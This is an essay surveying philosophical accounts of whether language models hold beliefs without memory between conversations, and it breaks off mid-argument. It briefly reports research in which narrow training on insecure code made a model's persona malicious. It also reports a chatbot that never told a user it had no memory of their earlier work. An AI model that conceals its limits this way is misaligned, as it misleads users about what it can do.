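# Do language models hold beliefs or views without lasting memory or commitment?

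## What is being asked, and what does a language model keep when a conversation ends?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text and then produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users routinely describe them as thinking or believing things. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether this description is ever literally true. The question has also reached the general press, where TIME (2026) asked whether AI systems "really possess the beliefs, preferences, and traits they simulate". One popular reason for answering no is that a chatbot forgets each conversation and never stands by what it said.

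Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether rent control is a just policy. The chatbot firmly replies that it is, because a tenant's claim to stay in her home outweighs a landlord's claim to the market price. The next day the user asks the same question in a new conversation. Without mentioning its earlier answer, the chatbot replies just as firmly that rent control is unjust, because it makes a few owners pay for a benefit that the whole city ought to fund.

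The case is invented, but milder versions are easy to find. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel describes asking ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes favoured eggs, and sometimes expressed no preference until he pressed it. By contrast, he noted that models' answers about the capital of France were very stable.

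What people conclude from such reversals is often some version of the complaint in *The personhood trap*, an article on why chatbots seem like people, which criticises users for attributing "fixed beliefs" to a machine "with no persistent self". Written out in steps, the popular argument goes like this:

1. Beliefs and views last, and whoever holds them stands by them.
2. A language model retains nothing between one conversation and the next.
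3. A language model stands by nothing that it has produced.
4. Therefore a language model has neither beliefs nor views.

Under the first premise, a belief or view must last, and whoever holds it must stand by it. Someone who thinks on Monday that rent control is just will normally still think so on Tuesday, and if she has told her friends, they can ask her to defend the claim or admit that she has changed her mind. Premise 2 is that a language model doesn't meet the first requirement, and premise 3 is that it doesn't meet the second.

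Other sceptics reach the same conclusion without mentioning memory. *Conversations with Chatbots*, for instance, argues that the design of chatbots and the tasks they perform to process language have so far given us no good reason to credit them with beliefs, intentions or knowledge. That argument would also apply to a chatbot with perfect recall, whereas the popular argument depends on chatbots forgetting and lacking commitment.

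### Belief, credence, opinion and commitment

The popular argument treats beliefs and views as one thing, as ordinary speech often does. They differ in ways that matter here.

To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who opens the second kitchen drawer to get the scissors believes that the scissors are in it. She may never have said so or even thought about it, but opening that drawer shows that she believes it. Philosophers usually call belief a propositional attitude, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains as a mental state expressing some attitude towards the truth of a proposition. A proposition is what a "that" clause states, such as that the scissors are in the drawer or that rent control is just. Theories differ on what a person or a machine needs in order to have such an attitude.

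Credence is confidence in a proposition, measured on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A commuter who accepts a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain has a credence of about 0.7 that it will rain, and she may pack an umbrella without believing outright that she will need it. Decision theorists often call credence "belief", which causes confusion. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) is a dialogue about this confusion. In it, a speaker mentions a model's beliefs and, when questioned, retreats to "subjective distributions", then to a plain probability distribution, then to a "belief-like representation". Someone in the audience then asks what that last term means.

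An opinion, or view, is a position that a thinker has settled on and would put into words. A woman who reads about a plan to close her street to cars, weighs the quieter evenings against the longer drive to work, and decides she opposes it has an opinion about the plan. She also has a belief about where her scissors are, but that belief isn't an opinion in this sense.

To commit oneself to a claim is to take on an obligation to defend it, act on it or withdraw it. If a woman announces at a public meeting that a plan will double the traffic on the next street, her neighbours may ask for evidence, and she owes them either that or a retraction. People can commit themselves to things they do not believe, as a spokesman does when he defends a company decision he privately thinks is foolish. They also believe many things that they never commit themselves to in front of anyone.

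At any given moment, a person isn't thinking about most of what she believes. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that his sister lives in Leeds. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one he holds even when he isn't thinking about it. When he names his next of kin on a form and thinks of Leeds, the belief becomes occurrent, or active. The claim that beliefs last is most plausible for standing beliefs, since the thought of Leeds may last only a second.

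None of these definitions mentions consciousness, and many theories of belief don't require it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which surveys philosophical theories of belief and desire to see which could apply to AI systems, separates accounts on which a believer must be disposed to have conscious experiences from accounts that require only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states. The second kind had influential defenders long before chatbots existed. Schwitzgebel favors the first kind and thinks that a being with no conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer. But he expects people to need a word for what such a being would share with ordinary believers, and proposes "belief*" for belief minus any commitment about consciousness. So one can ask whether a language model has beliefs or opinions while leaving open whether it is conscious.

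### How a model produces an answer

Premise 2 is a claim about how language models work, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains. A language model is a network of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the connection's weight, adds up the products, transforms the total and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, until the network does its task well. After that, the weights stay the same in every conversation with every user until the developers train the model again.

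The task, to begin with, is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a very high probability and "cheese" a very low one. The text the network uses to calculate these probabilities is called the context. A separate step then chooses a token, typically by a random draw weighted toward likelier tokens, and adds it to the end of the context. The network runs again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred such rounds.

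The random draw is enough to produce the rent-control case. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a reply that begins in favour of the policy and 0.3 to one that begins against it, the chance that two separate conversations end up on opposite sides is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Even with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, nearly one pair in ten would disagree. The firm tone of each reply is little guide to these probabilities, because once "Yes" is in the context, the network computes everything after it as a continuation of that answer, and the argument that follows can show no sign of doubt.

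The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares such contradictions to those in a book. In his example, the best food is pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. Asking what the book really thinks would be odd, because it is a book.

The 0.7 in the example is the probability that certain words come next, not the model's credence in the proposition that rent control is just. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explained that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He also held that a bare model fundamentally does nothing except predict sequences. Millière and Buckner think this kind of inference is a mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. In their view, it treats the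 objective that shaped a network as a full description of what the trained network does, and it overlooks the training that comes after next-token prediction.

A bare model also only continues text, and the software around it sets up the conversation. In the simple set-up that Shanahan described, the software puts a preface, which the user never sees, before the user's question. The preface introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a few sample questions with answers. After the user's question, the software adds a label marking the agent's turn, and the model continues from there. When the user sends a second message, the software submits the whole text again, including the first question and reply. *The Mechanics of Misdirection* (2025), a blog post that reprints *The personhood trap*, calls this a "scripting trick" that makes text prediction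 feel like a persistent dialogue.

In effect, the model therefore rereads the whole conversation at every turn. It can refer to something the user wrote earlier because the words are still in the context. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Keeling and Street (2026) quote at length in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argues that this written record is the only continuity, even within a single chat. Each step is a separate processing event, and a data centre in Vancouver might handle one message, a centre in Virginia the next and one in Texas the one after. Keeling and Street accept that several copies of a model may take part in one conversation, but they dispute Birch's conclusions about the character that users talk to. They point out that copies of the same model have the same weights and would respond to the same text with the same dispositions.

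The last step is post-training. Training a model to predict text across trillions of words produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its outputs, so that replies people judge helpful, honest and harmless become more probable. Shanahan illustrated the effect with an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A base model given the words "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with high praise or a crude insult. If the human raters were told to prefer political neutrality, the likely continuation would become something like "a well-known politician".

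Post-training does this across thousands of topics at once and produces a recognisable character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the model as simulating an "Assistant" whose traits are a key influence on the chatbot's behaviour. These traits also seem to be linked. TIME mentions experiments in which researchers trained a model narrowly to write insecure code and found that its wider personality had turned malicious.

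This kind of training probably also explains much of what chatbots say when people ask about their opinions. A writer for International Policy Digest asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whether they had opinions, giving political and religious subjects as examples. Both said they had no personal opinions or beliefs. But when asked about apple pie, Bard said it liked it and praised the buttery crust. Both kinds of reply are weak evidence about whether chatbots have opinions.

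### What is left afterwards

The rent-control conversation does not change the model's weights. When the user closes it, the weights still hold everything the network learned in training, including English grammar, the capital of France, the standard arguments for and against rent control, and the Assistant's manner.

The context does not carry over to the next conversation. A transcript may remain on the user's screen or the company's servers, but the new context does not include it unless something stores the old text and supplies it again. In products with persistent memory, software around the model does this, and the model's weights still do not change.

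*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents people who wrote to a chatbot as if it could see their earlier sessions. One user asked it to recover an instruction they had previously given it and since forgotten. Another opened with "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", pasted in a script, and objected when the chatbot described the code only in general terms. The chatbot asked for more detail but never directly stated that it had no memory of the earlier work. The study reasonably did not count users who pasted the lost conversation back in, since they seem to know that the model cannot remember without help.

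On the second day of the rent-control case, the model has the same weights but no trace of the first day's answer. If the user typed the same words and the software put the same preface in front of them, the network would compute essentially the same probabilities on both days (0.7 and 0.3 in the invented example), and the two replies would differ because the random draw came out differently.

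## What must a system do, or contain, to count as believing something?

In the rent-control case, the model's answers changed even though its weights stayed the same. Whether such a model could still believe something depends on what belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some consider only how a system behaves and would behave. Others also require an internal state that represents the fact in question, or an ability to check claims against the world. Memory and stability matter much more in some of these accounts than in others.

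### Belief as a tool of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will do what its maker built it for, as people do with alarm clocks (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). Taking the intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A thirsty antelope that can see a pool presumably wants to drink and believes that there is water in front of it, so one expects it to walk to the pool unless it also believes that a lion is lying there.

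Dennett held that a system really has the beliefs the intentional stance ascribes to it if that stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour and no other practical method would do as well. Nobody needs to find those beliefs written down inside the system. This is a form of interpretationism, the theory that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of and predict its behaviour. Dennett limited which beliefs one may ascribe. On his view a thermostat has no beliefs about rooms, because it can't distinguish a room from anything else, though it can be useful to treat it as believing that something is wrong and needs correcting.

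Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5, using a deliberately obscure fact. He asked whether the novelist Honoré de Balzac ever married, and ChatGPT replied that he married Ewelina Hańska in 1850 and, when asked where, named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked other questions that depended on this fact. ChatGPT denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, said that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and explained that the town mattered to Balzac because he had married a woman he deeply loved there. Finally, Frankish described Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac and who wants to visit the town where her favourite author married, and ChatGPT directed her to Berdychiv.

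Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these replies without crediting ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Predicting them from physics is impractical for a network of billions of weights. From the design stance, you can predict that the replies will suit the questions, but not what they will be. He compares this to using a model trained on a language you cannot read, where you would expect fitting replies but have no idea of their content. He accepts that ChatGPT could instead be credited with beliefs about which sentences make good replies, but he suspects that both descriptions would predict the same behaviour, in which case an interpretationist has no reason to choose between them. On this basis, he attributes many beliefs to language models, but only one basic desire, which is to play a kind of conversational game.

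The session is better evidence of a belief that lasts for one conversation than of one that lasts longer. Once "Berdychiv" had appeared, it was in the context for every later reply. An observer who had seen the reply naming the town could predict most of the rest by assuming only that ChatGPT would stay consistent. The weights' contribution shows most clearly in that first answer, which was not fully consistent across trials. In another trial, ChatGPT answered that Balzac had married in Paris.

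Dennett's criterion doesn't mention memory, but it does require some stability, since nobody can predict a system whose answers change at random. How much stability it requires depends on what one is trying to predict. If one is predicting only the rest of a single conversation, the system's answers need to stay the same only until that conversation ends.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

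Schwitzgebel also emphasizes surface patterns. On his dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, infer and react as someone who takes it to be true would. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A woman who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil when she sees a pair, and think a little less of the taste of a friend who buys some. She may keep quiet if the friend is sensitive and proud of the purchase, because such dispositions take effect only when nothing interferes. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel in certain ways, whatever in the brain produces the tendency.

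Schwitzgebel defends the account partly by asking why anyone cares what other people believe. Suppose one friend believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and another has exactly the same tendencies but a radically different internal architecture, so a strict theorist calls her state "schmelief". Anyone choosing birthday presents for both would want a word for what they have in common, and would soon use it wherever we now use "belief". Some philosophers object that a scientific theory of belief ought to describe the underlying mechanisms. He replies that this would give us a science of belief in humans or mammals, and would decide whether machines and aliens can have beliefs before anyone had investigated.

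Unlike Dennett, he counts conscious experiences, such as surprise when things turn out otherwise, among the relevant dispositions, but belief* leaves them out. A language model has the belief* that P, where P is any proposition, if it meets conditions along these lines:

1. It consistently produces P, or text to the same effect, when someone asks directly about P.
2. It frequently produces P, or text consistent with P, when P bears on something else it is writing, for instance when someone asks about a further claim that P would support.
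3. It rarely denies P, professes ignorance about P, or denies anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply a further claim Q, and the truth of Q matters to the text that it is about to write, it commonly produces Q or enters a state that makes it easier to produce Q later.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable, unless it meets new evidence against P.

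Schwitzgebel thinks the vagueness of words like "consistently" and "rarely" is a virtue, since ordinary talk of beliefs and personality traits is just as vague. In early 2025, he judged that language models did not generally meet the conditions, because they invented facts, changed their answers, retracted statements after a little coaxing, drew tangled inferences, and didn't consistently "remember" their earlier commitments.

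One of his examples is the periodic table. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. Claude began by naming iron. It then reasoned that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element must have number 27, which it said was iron. Next it listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times Claude simply got the question right or wrong. His other example is ChatGPT 4.5's changing verdicts on waffles and eggs. He doesn't think it is right to speak of a belief* in either case.

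Better models should stop making mistakes about the periodic table, because those questions have correct answers and training rewards giving them. Nothing similar pushes a model towards a consistent preference between waffles and eggs, so even a far more capable model could praise waffles in one conversation and eggs in the next. The verdict on matters of taste has therefore probably held up better than the verdict on manganese.

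Schwitzgebel makes an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France. On these facts, models answer steadily and also draw the right inferences from their answers, which he considers probably enough for belief*. He also warns against setting the bar too high, given how inconsistent people are. It is hard to tell where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and he expects no sharp line. Whether to ascribe a belief* depends on whether the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

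Stability is an explicit condition here, and it applies to a set of dispositions. Glass is fragile on both Monday and Tuesday without keeping a record of Monday. Similarly, a model can be disposed to answer "Paris" in every conversation without access to earlier ones.

### Belief as a state inside the system

According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state that stands for a state of affairs and guides reasoning and action. Two systems could therefore behave alike yet differ in what they believe, if such a state produces the behaviour in one and something else produces it in the other.

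Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire combines the two in some way. They draw five tests of representation from the philosophical literature:

- An internal state must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- It must make a difference to what the system does.
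- It must take part in reasoning that makes ordinary sense.
- Its structure must mirror what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- It must come from a process that selected it for its job, as evolution selected the state in a toad's visual system that responds to small, dark, moving things.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude, from experiments that read and alter models' internal activity, that there is strong evidence that language models pass all five.

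Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A chatbot mostly produces text, but they point out that a person whose whole life took place through text could surely have beliefs and desires. They also consider agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools such as code editors and web browsers. A coding agent breaks a goal into parts, writes and tests a program, and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a particular file contains the error.

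Three things complicate that description. The agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Its behaviour reflects several layers of training and prompting with no clear order of priority. And it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs, as one would expect a genuine believer to do. This last complication is the closest any of these theorists comes to the popular argument. Goldstein and Levinstein do not treat it as decisive, and it applies less to products that add persistent memory.

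They worry more about instability. If a small change of wording produces very different behaviour, it becomes hard to see the model as pursuing steady goals based on steady beliefs. They call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. It is also a problem for representationalists, because an internal state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not play the role of a belief.

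Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of who the believer is. Or the model may have steady beliefs and a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could explain why a landlord and a tenant get different answers about rent control. It can't explain why one user gets different answers when she types the same words twice, since what would please her hasn't changed. Random sampling is enough to explain that difference.

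### Four conditions on an internal belief

How would anyone recognise a belief inside a network? With people there are ways around the problem. To find out how confident someone is that it will rain, one can ask her for a number x between 0 and 1, and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

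which is largest when x = p. With a credence of 0.7 she expects 79 cents for answering 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain, so honesty pays. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that this fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the network marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses the mark in working out what to produce. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like.

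**Accuracy** requires the representation to mostly mark truths as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, but not whether string theory is correct. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts in the same way, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Accuracy can't be the only condition, because other properties coincide with truth on easy questions. A representation that marked what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, would also pass.

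The model's representation of what is true should be **coherent**. If it gives "Paris is in France" a credence of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since they describe the same situation. A method that reads the model's confidence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two sentences joined by "and".

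The **uniformity** condition says that the same representation should work across subjects. If a network marked truths about the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities in unrelated ways, it might still track the truth within each subject, but it would have no single representation of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't already know.

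For a representation to count as a belief, the model should use it to produce its output. Suppose a model internally marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and, given the choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day, recommends the umbrella. If researchers switch the mark to false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the change is evidence that the model was using the mark.

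All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model satisfies them well enough. They consider adding a fifth condition, stability over time, but decide against it for now, partly because philosophers agree far more about how a person's beliefs should fit together at one moment than about how they should relate over time. They think it may be reasonable to expect some continuity within a single conversation. They list forgetting between conversations among the practical advantages of studying a language model, because the researcher can start every test from exactly the same state.

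### Belief as an answer to a shared world

In Shanahan's view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world, a requirement that has little to do with stability. In his original paper, he accepted that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does, but he noted that saying Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech. People who disagree about Burundi can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or go themselves. A system need not check every claim, but Shanahan thought it must be able to do so before talk of belief is fully appropriate.

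Many readers took Shanahan to be claiming that a next-token predictor can't possibly believe anything, a reading he rejected in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). His point was about how we use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, who approached philosophical problems by looking at how people use the terms involved. When Shanahan writes that models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. He suggests that the word belongs originally to situations where someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks in, and changes what she says and does, whereas a simple chatbot has no way to look.

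Shanahan thinks the word "believes" needs less caution as developers add abilities to a system. A bare model is too passive for the word to fit at all. A chatbot at least behaves, and he thinks it natural to speak loosely of what it "thinks". The word fits better once the system can take in images, fetch web pages and run programs, and better still when it has a camera and can move a robot or a figure in a virtual world. In the original paper he was wary even of these additions, because a system that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the kennel rather than the dog, and a robot that fetches a sponge on request may have a tiny repertoire of language compared with a person's. Many chatbots can now search the web and read images, so on his view the word already fits them somewhat better than it fits the simple chatbot he was mainly discussing.

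Shanahan's requirement is easiest to dispute when the believer plainly has a mind but is cut off from the world, like the person whose life takes place entirely through text. Like a chatbot, she can't look in the pot, but both can ask someone who has looked and change their minds when he answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument about revision by the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton reasons that a person has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong evidence against it, and that she ought to do only what she is able to do. An attitude she is unable to revise is therefore not a belief. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, however good the evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. If a user supplied convincing reports that France had moved its capital to Lyon, a good model would reason accordingly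 until the conversation ended, then start from Paris again in the next one. They conclude that even on Helton's argument a model could have occurrent beliefs, which exist in the network's temporary activity, without having standing ones. The objection to the weights is then that they retain "Paris" too firmly, which is the reverse of the popular objection.

Shanahan doesn't require memory of past conversations for belief. The woman at the pot needs to remember what she saw only long enough to act on it and report back.

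### The case for a lower bar

Other philosophers think critics have asked too much of language models. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two common ways of arguing that models have no mental states and find neither conclusive.

One argument against attributing beliefs to language models is that their performance is unreliable. If a pupil does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. Critics suspect the same of a model that solves a problem and then fails at a slight variation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive tokens and not single letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People fail in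 patterned ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. It is also unclear which human features a believer has to share. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it's far from obvious that a being without this discomfort would have no beliefs.

These replies work well for a model that answers "Paris" 999 times and "Lyon" once, because the odd answer departs from a settled pattern. They work much less well for a model that favours rent control in 70 conversations out of 100 and opposes it in the other 30, because nobody could say which answers were the slips. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently bad pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a mental ability, so the practical question is how bad a given model's pattern is.

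The other argument is that models only predict the next token, or only multiply tables of numbers, so beliefs aren't needed to explain what they do. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a description of neurons firing doesn't usually stop people from explaining one another's actions by their beliefs. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help predict which one a model will produce. This complements Millière and Buckner's charge of a redescription fallacy.

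Grzankowski and colleagues recommend a "modest inflationism", the view that we can legitimately ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs to language models, but should be more cautious about demanding ones such as conscious experience. Their main example is F-belief, named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system has an F-belief if it contains an internal state that can be true or false and that has the effects people ordinarily expect of a belief. They allow that human belief may involve more than this, but they hold that F-belief would still be a genuine mental state, and that a model with F-beliefs would have something real in common with human believers.

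They also treat people's readiness to describe chatbots in mental terms as some evidence, open to correction, about what words like "belief" cover. Shevlin, one of the four, later argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that such talk has grown in large part because companies chose to build systems that are humanlike in conversation. This weakens the evidence, because the impression that a product has a mind is less informative if its makers designed it to seem minded.

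Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much bolder position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Cappelen and Dever argue directly that models have beliefs and desires because models can answer questions and make suggestions, rather than starting with a theory of belief and testing models against it. The argument is appealing because we would normally take someone who can answer a question about France to know something about France. A critic will reply that the word "answer" already assumes what is in dispute, and that a recorded train announcement also tells passengers which platform to use. Much then depends on whether the kind of flexibility Frankish found in the Balzac session is enough to distinguish a model from a recording.

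Shevlin prefers not to demand a yes-or-no answer. He proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", to which one can ascribe states like belief and desire in a limited way. He considers belief a fairly shallow concept, one that depends little on how a system works inside, and suggests treating it as a matter of degree along several dimensions. One could then credit a model with more of what belief involves than a thermostat has, but less than a person has. Shevlin sets consciousness aside and uses a deliberately undemanding notion of mental content, so anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness or a richer kind of content will find the proposal incomplete. It does fit the evidence about stability, which is also a matter of degree.

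### One proposition under every account

The table applies these accounts to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, for an ordinary chatbot that mainly exchanges text.

| Account | What believing it takes | Does the chatbot qualify? | Role of memory or stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The belief predicts its replies better than any practical alternative | Yes | Replies steady enough to predict |
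| Belief* | It says so, infers from it and rarely denies it | Probably | Relatively stable dispositions |
| Belief* plus conscious experience | The same, with feelings such as surprise at hearing otherwise | Borderline at best, if it is not conscious | Relatively stable dispositions |
| Representation plus dispositions to act | An internal state stands for the fact and guides action | Representation likely, action uncertain | Steady guidance across prompts; lack of memory is a complication |
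| Four conditions | An internal mark of truth is accurate, coherent, uniform and in use | Unsettled | No condition over time |
| Shared world | It can find things out and revise what it says | Only loosely; more fully with tools, cameras or a body | No condition on memory |
| F-belief | An internal state has this content and a belief's usual effects | Plausibly | Isolated failures are tolerable |
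| Ability to answer | It can answer questions about the capital | Yes | No separate condition |
| Graded belief | It has belief-like states to some degree | To a degree | Plausibly one dimension among several |

On every account, a believer must be able to use a fact to answer differently worded questions, draw inferences or choose what to do. Producing the right sentence once is not enough. No account requires a believer to recall earlier conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest, but they treat forgetting as one consideration among several. Stability is more plausibly a requirement, because it is an explicit condition of belief* and because prediction and the guidance of action both presuppose it.

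The accounts differ more over rent control than over Paris. If a model's answers about rent control split 70 to 30, someone who takes the intentional stance can't predict which side it will argue for next, and the model fails Schwitzgebel's conditions of consistency and stability. Neither account therefore supports crediting it with a belief that the policy is just. On a representationalist account, the model might still have a belief, because the network could contain a stable representation of the policy as just or unjust that its replies only sometimes reflect. The replies alone can't show whether it does.

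## Does believing require remembering earlier conversations?

Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France can't say when they learned it. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which covers dated events in a person's own life, such as a school trip to Paris, from semantic memory, which covers words, concepts and facts. He called semantic memory "a mental thesaurus". Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* that he offered the distinction mainly as a convenience and did not insist that the mind contains two separate stores.

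A language model's weights work roughly like semantic memory. After training, a model can answer that the capital of France is Paris, but it has no record of the pages it learned this from. Premise 2 of the popular argument, that a model retains nothing between conversations, is therefore false as stated. A model without persistent memory does lose a conversation once it drops out of the context, which is more like losing an episodic memory. But this counts against its having beliefs only if believing something requires remembering episodes.

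Ordinary forgetting suggests that believing doesn't require remembering earlier conversations. A woman glances at a station clock, believes that it is ten past three, and walks faster. By evening she has forgotten the clock, but that doesn't mean she never believed it was ten past three. She still remembers most of her day, though, and perhaps a believer needs a good deal of episodic memory even if no single memory is essential. People with severe amnesia are a harder test because they lack much of that memory.

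### What people with amnesia still believe

In 1953 a surgeon treated a young man's severe epilepsy by removing parts of the medial temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The man, whom researchers called H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no lasting new memories. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, a conference abstract about his case, he also could not recall episodes from his life before the operation, although his general knowledge of the world from that time was normal.

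When a researcher asked him for his favourite memory of his mother, he replied that she was just his mother. He knew that his father came from the South, and he explained that people there didn't celebrate Christmas with trees as they did in the North, but he couldn't describe a single event involving either parent. It would be strange to say that he had therefore stopped believing his father was a southerner.

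K.C., another much-studied patient, lost almost all of his hippocampus on both sides after a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of amnesic patients' close relationships, reports that he could not re-experience personal events from any part of his life, or imagine new ones. Yet he kept most of his pre-accident knowledge of the world and himself.

Both men learned these facts while their brains were healthy, so a sceptic could argue that people need episodic memory to acquire beliefs, even if they can keep them without it. That would matter for language models, which never had episodic memory. Duff and colleagues describe three young people whose situation is closer to a model's. They had suffered damage to the hippocampus early in life, one at birth and the others at the ages of four and nine. All three had severe trouble remembering events, both in tests and in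 daily life, but they learned to speak, attended mainstream schools, and scored in the low-average to average range on standard tests of language and factual knowledge.

Duff and colleagues do not think such cases show that semantic memory is independent of the hippocampus. In laboratory tests, people with this early form of amnesia learn new facts more slowly than others and learn fewer of them. But they do learn, and someone who has learned a school education's worth of facts while remembering hardly any of the lessons presumably believes many things.

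H.M. was much worse at learning new things. Researchers tried to teach him the meanings of eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed about seven rounds of practice, but H.M. had not learned a single word after twenty rounds, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. His short-term memory was intact, however, and he could follow a conversation and get a joke. If someone told him that it was raining, he could presumably believe it and ask for an umbrella, even though he would soon forget it. A chatbot without persistent memory is in a similar position at the end of each conversation.

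The comparison has limits, and some of them count against the model. H.M. could still learn some things. Five years after the operation he moved with his parents to a bungalow near Hartford, Connecticut, and after eight years of walking from room to room he could draw an accurate floor plan. He also knew that John F. Kennedy had been president and believed that he had been assassinated, which happened a decade after the operation. Enough repetition could leave a lasting trace in H.M.'s brain, whereas a deployed model's weights stay the same no matter how many users tell it the same thing.

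The old knowledge of patients with amnesia is also less complete than researchers once thought. Patients did well on the usual tests, such as naming a picture of an apple or matching a word to its definition, but Duff and colleagues describe more demanding tests on which they did worse. When asked to list everything they could about common words such as "shirt", patients produced about half as many features as other people. When shown 1,458 photographs instead of the usual hundred or fewer, they named fewer objects correctly and more often used a general word, such as "bird" for a cardinal. The hippocampus may therefore help to maintain old knowledge throughout life. But patients who list half as many features of a shirt still have many beliefs about shirts.

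H.M. also had much that a chatbot may lack. He felt and perceived things, enjoyed crosswords, and was pleased that research on his case had helped other people. The amnesia cases therefore can't show that a language model believes anything, only that forgetting past conversations isn't enough to rule it out.

### Could a believer be unable to change its mind?

A sceptic can drop the demand for episodic memory and turn to the argument about revision that Goldstein and Levinstein apply to models, since a model with fixed weights seems unable to change its mind in any lasting way. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, sets the argument out for people, in two premises and a conclusion:

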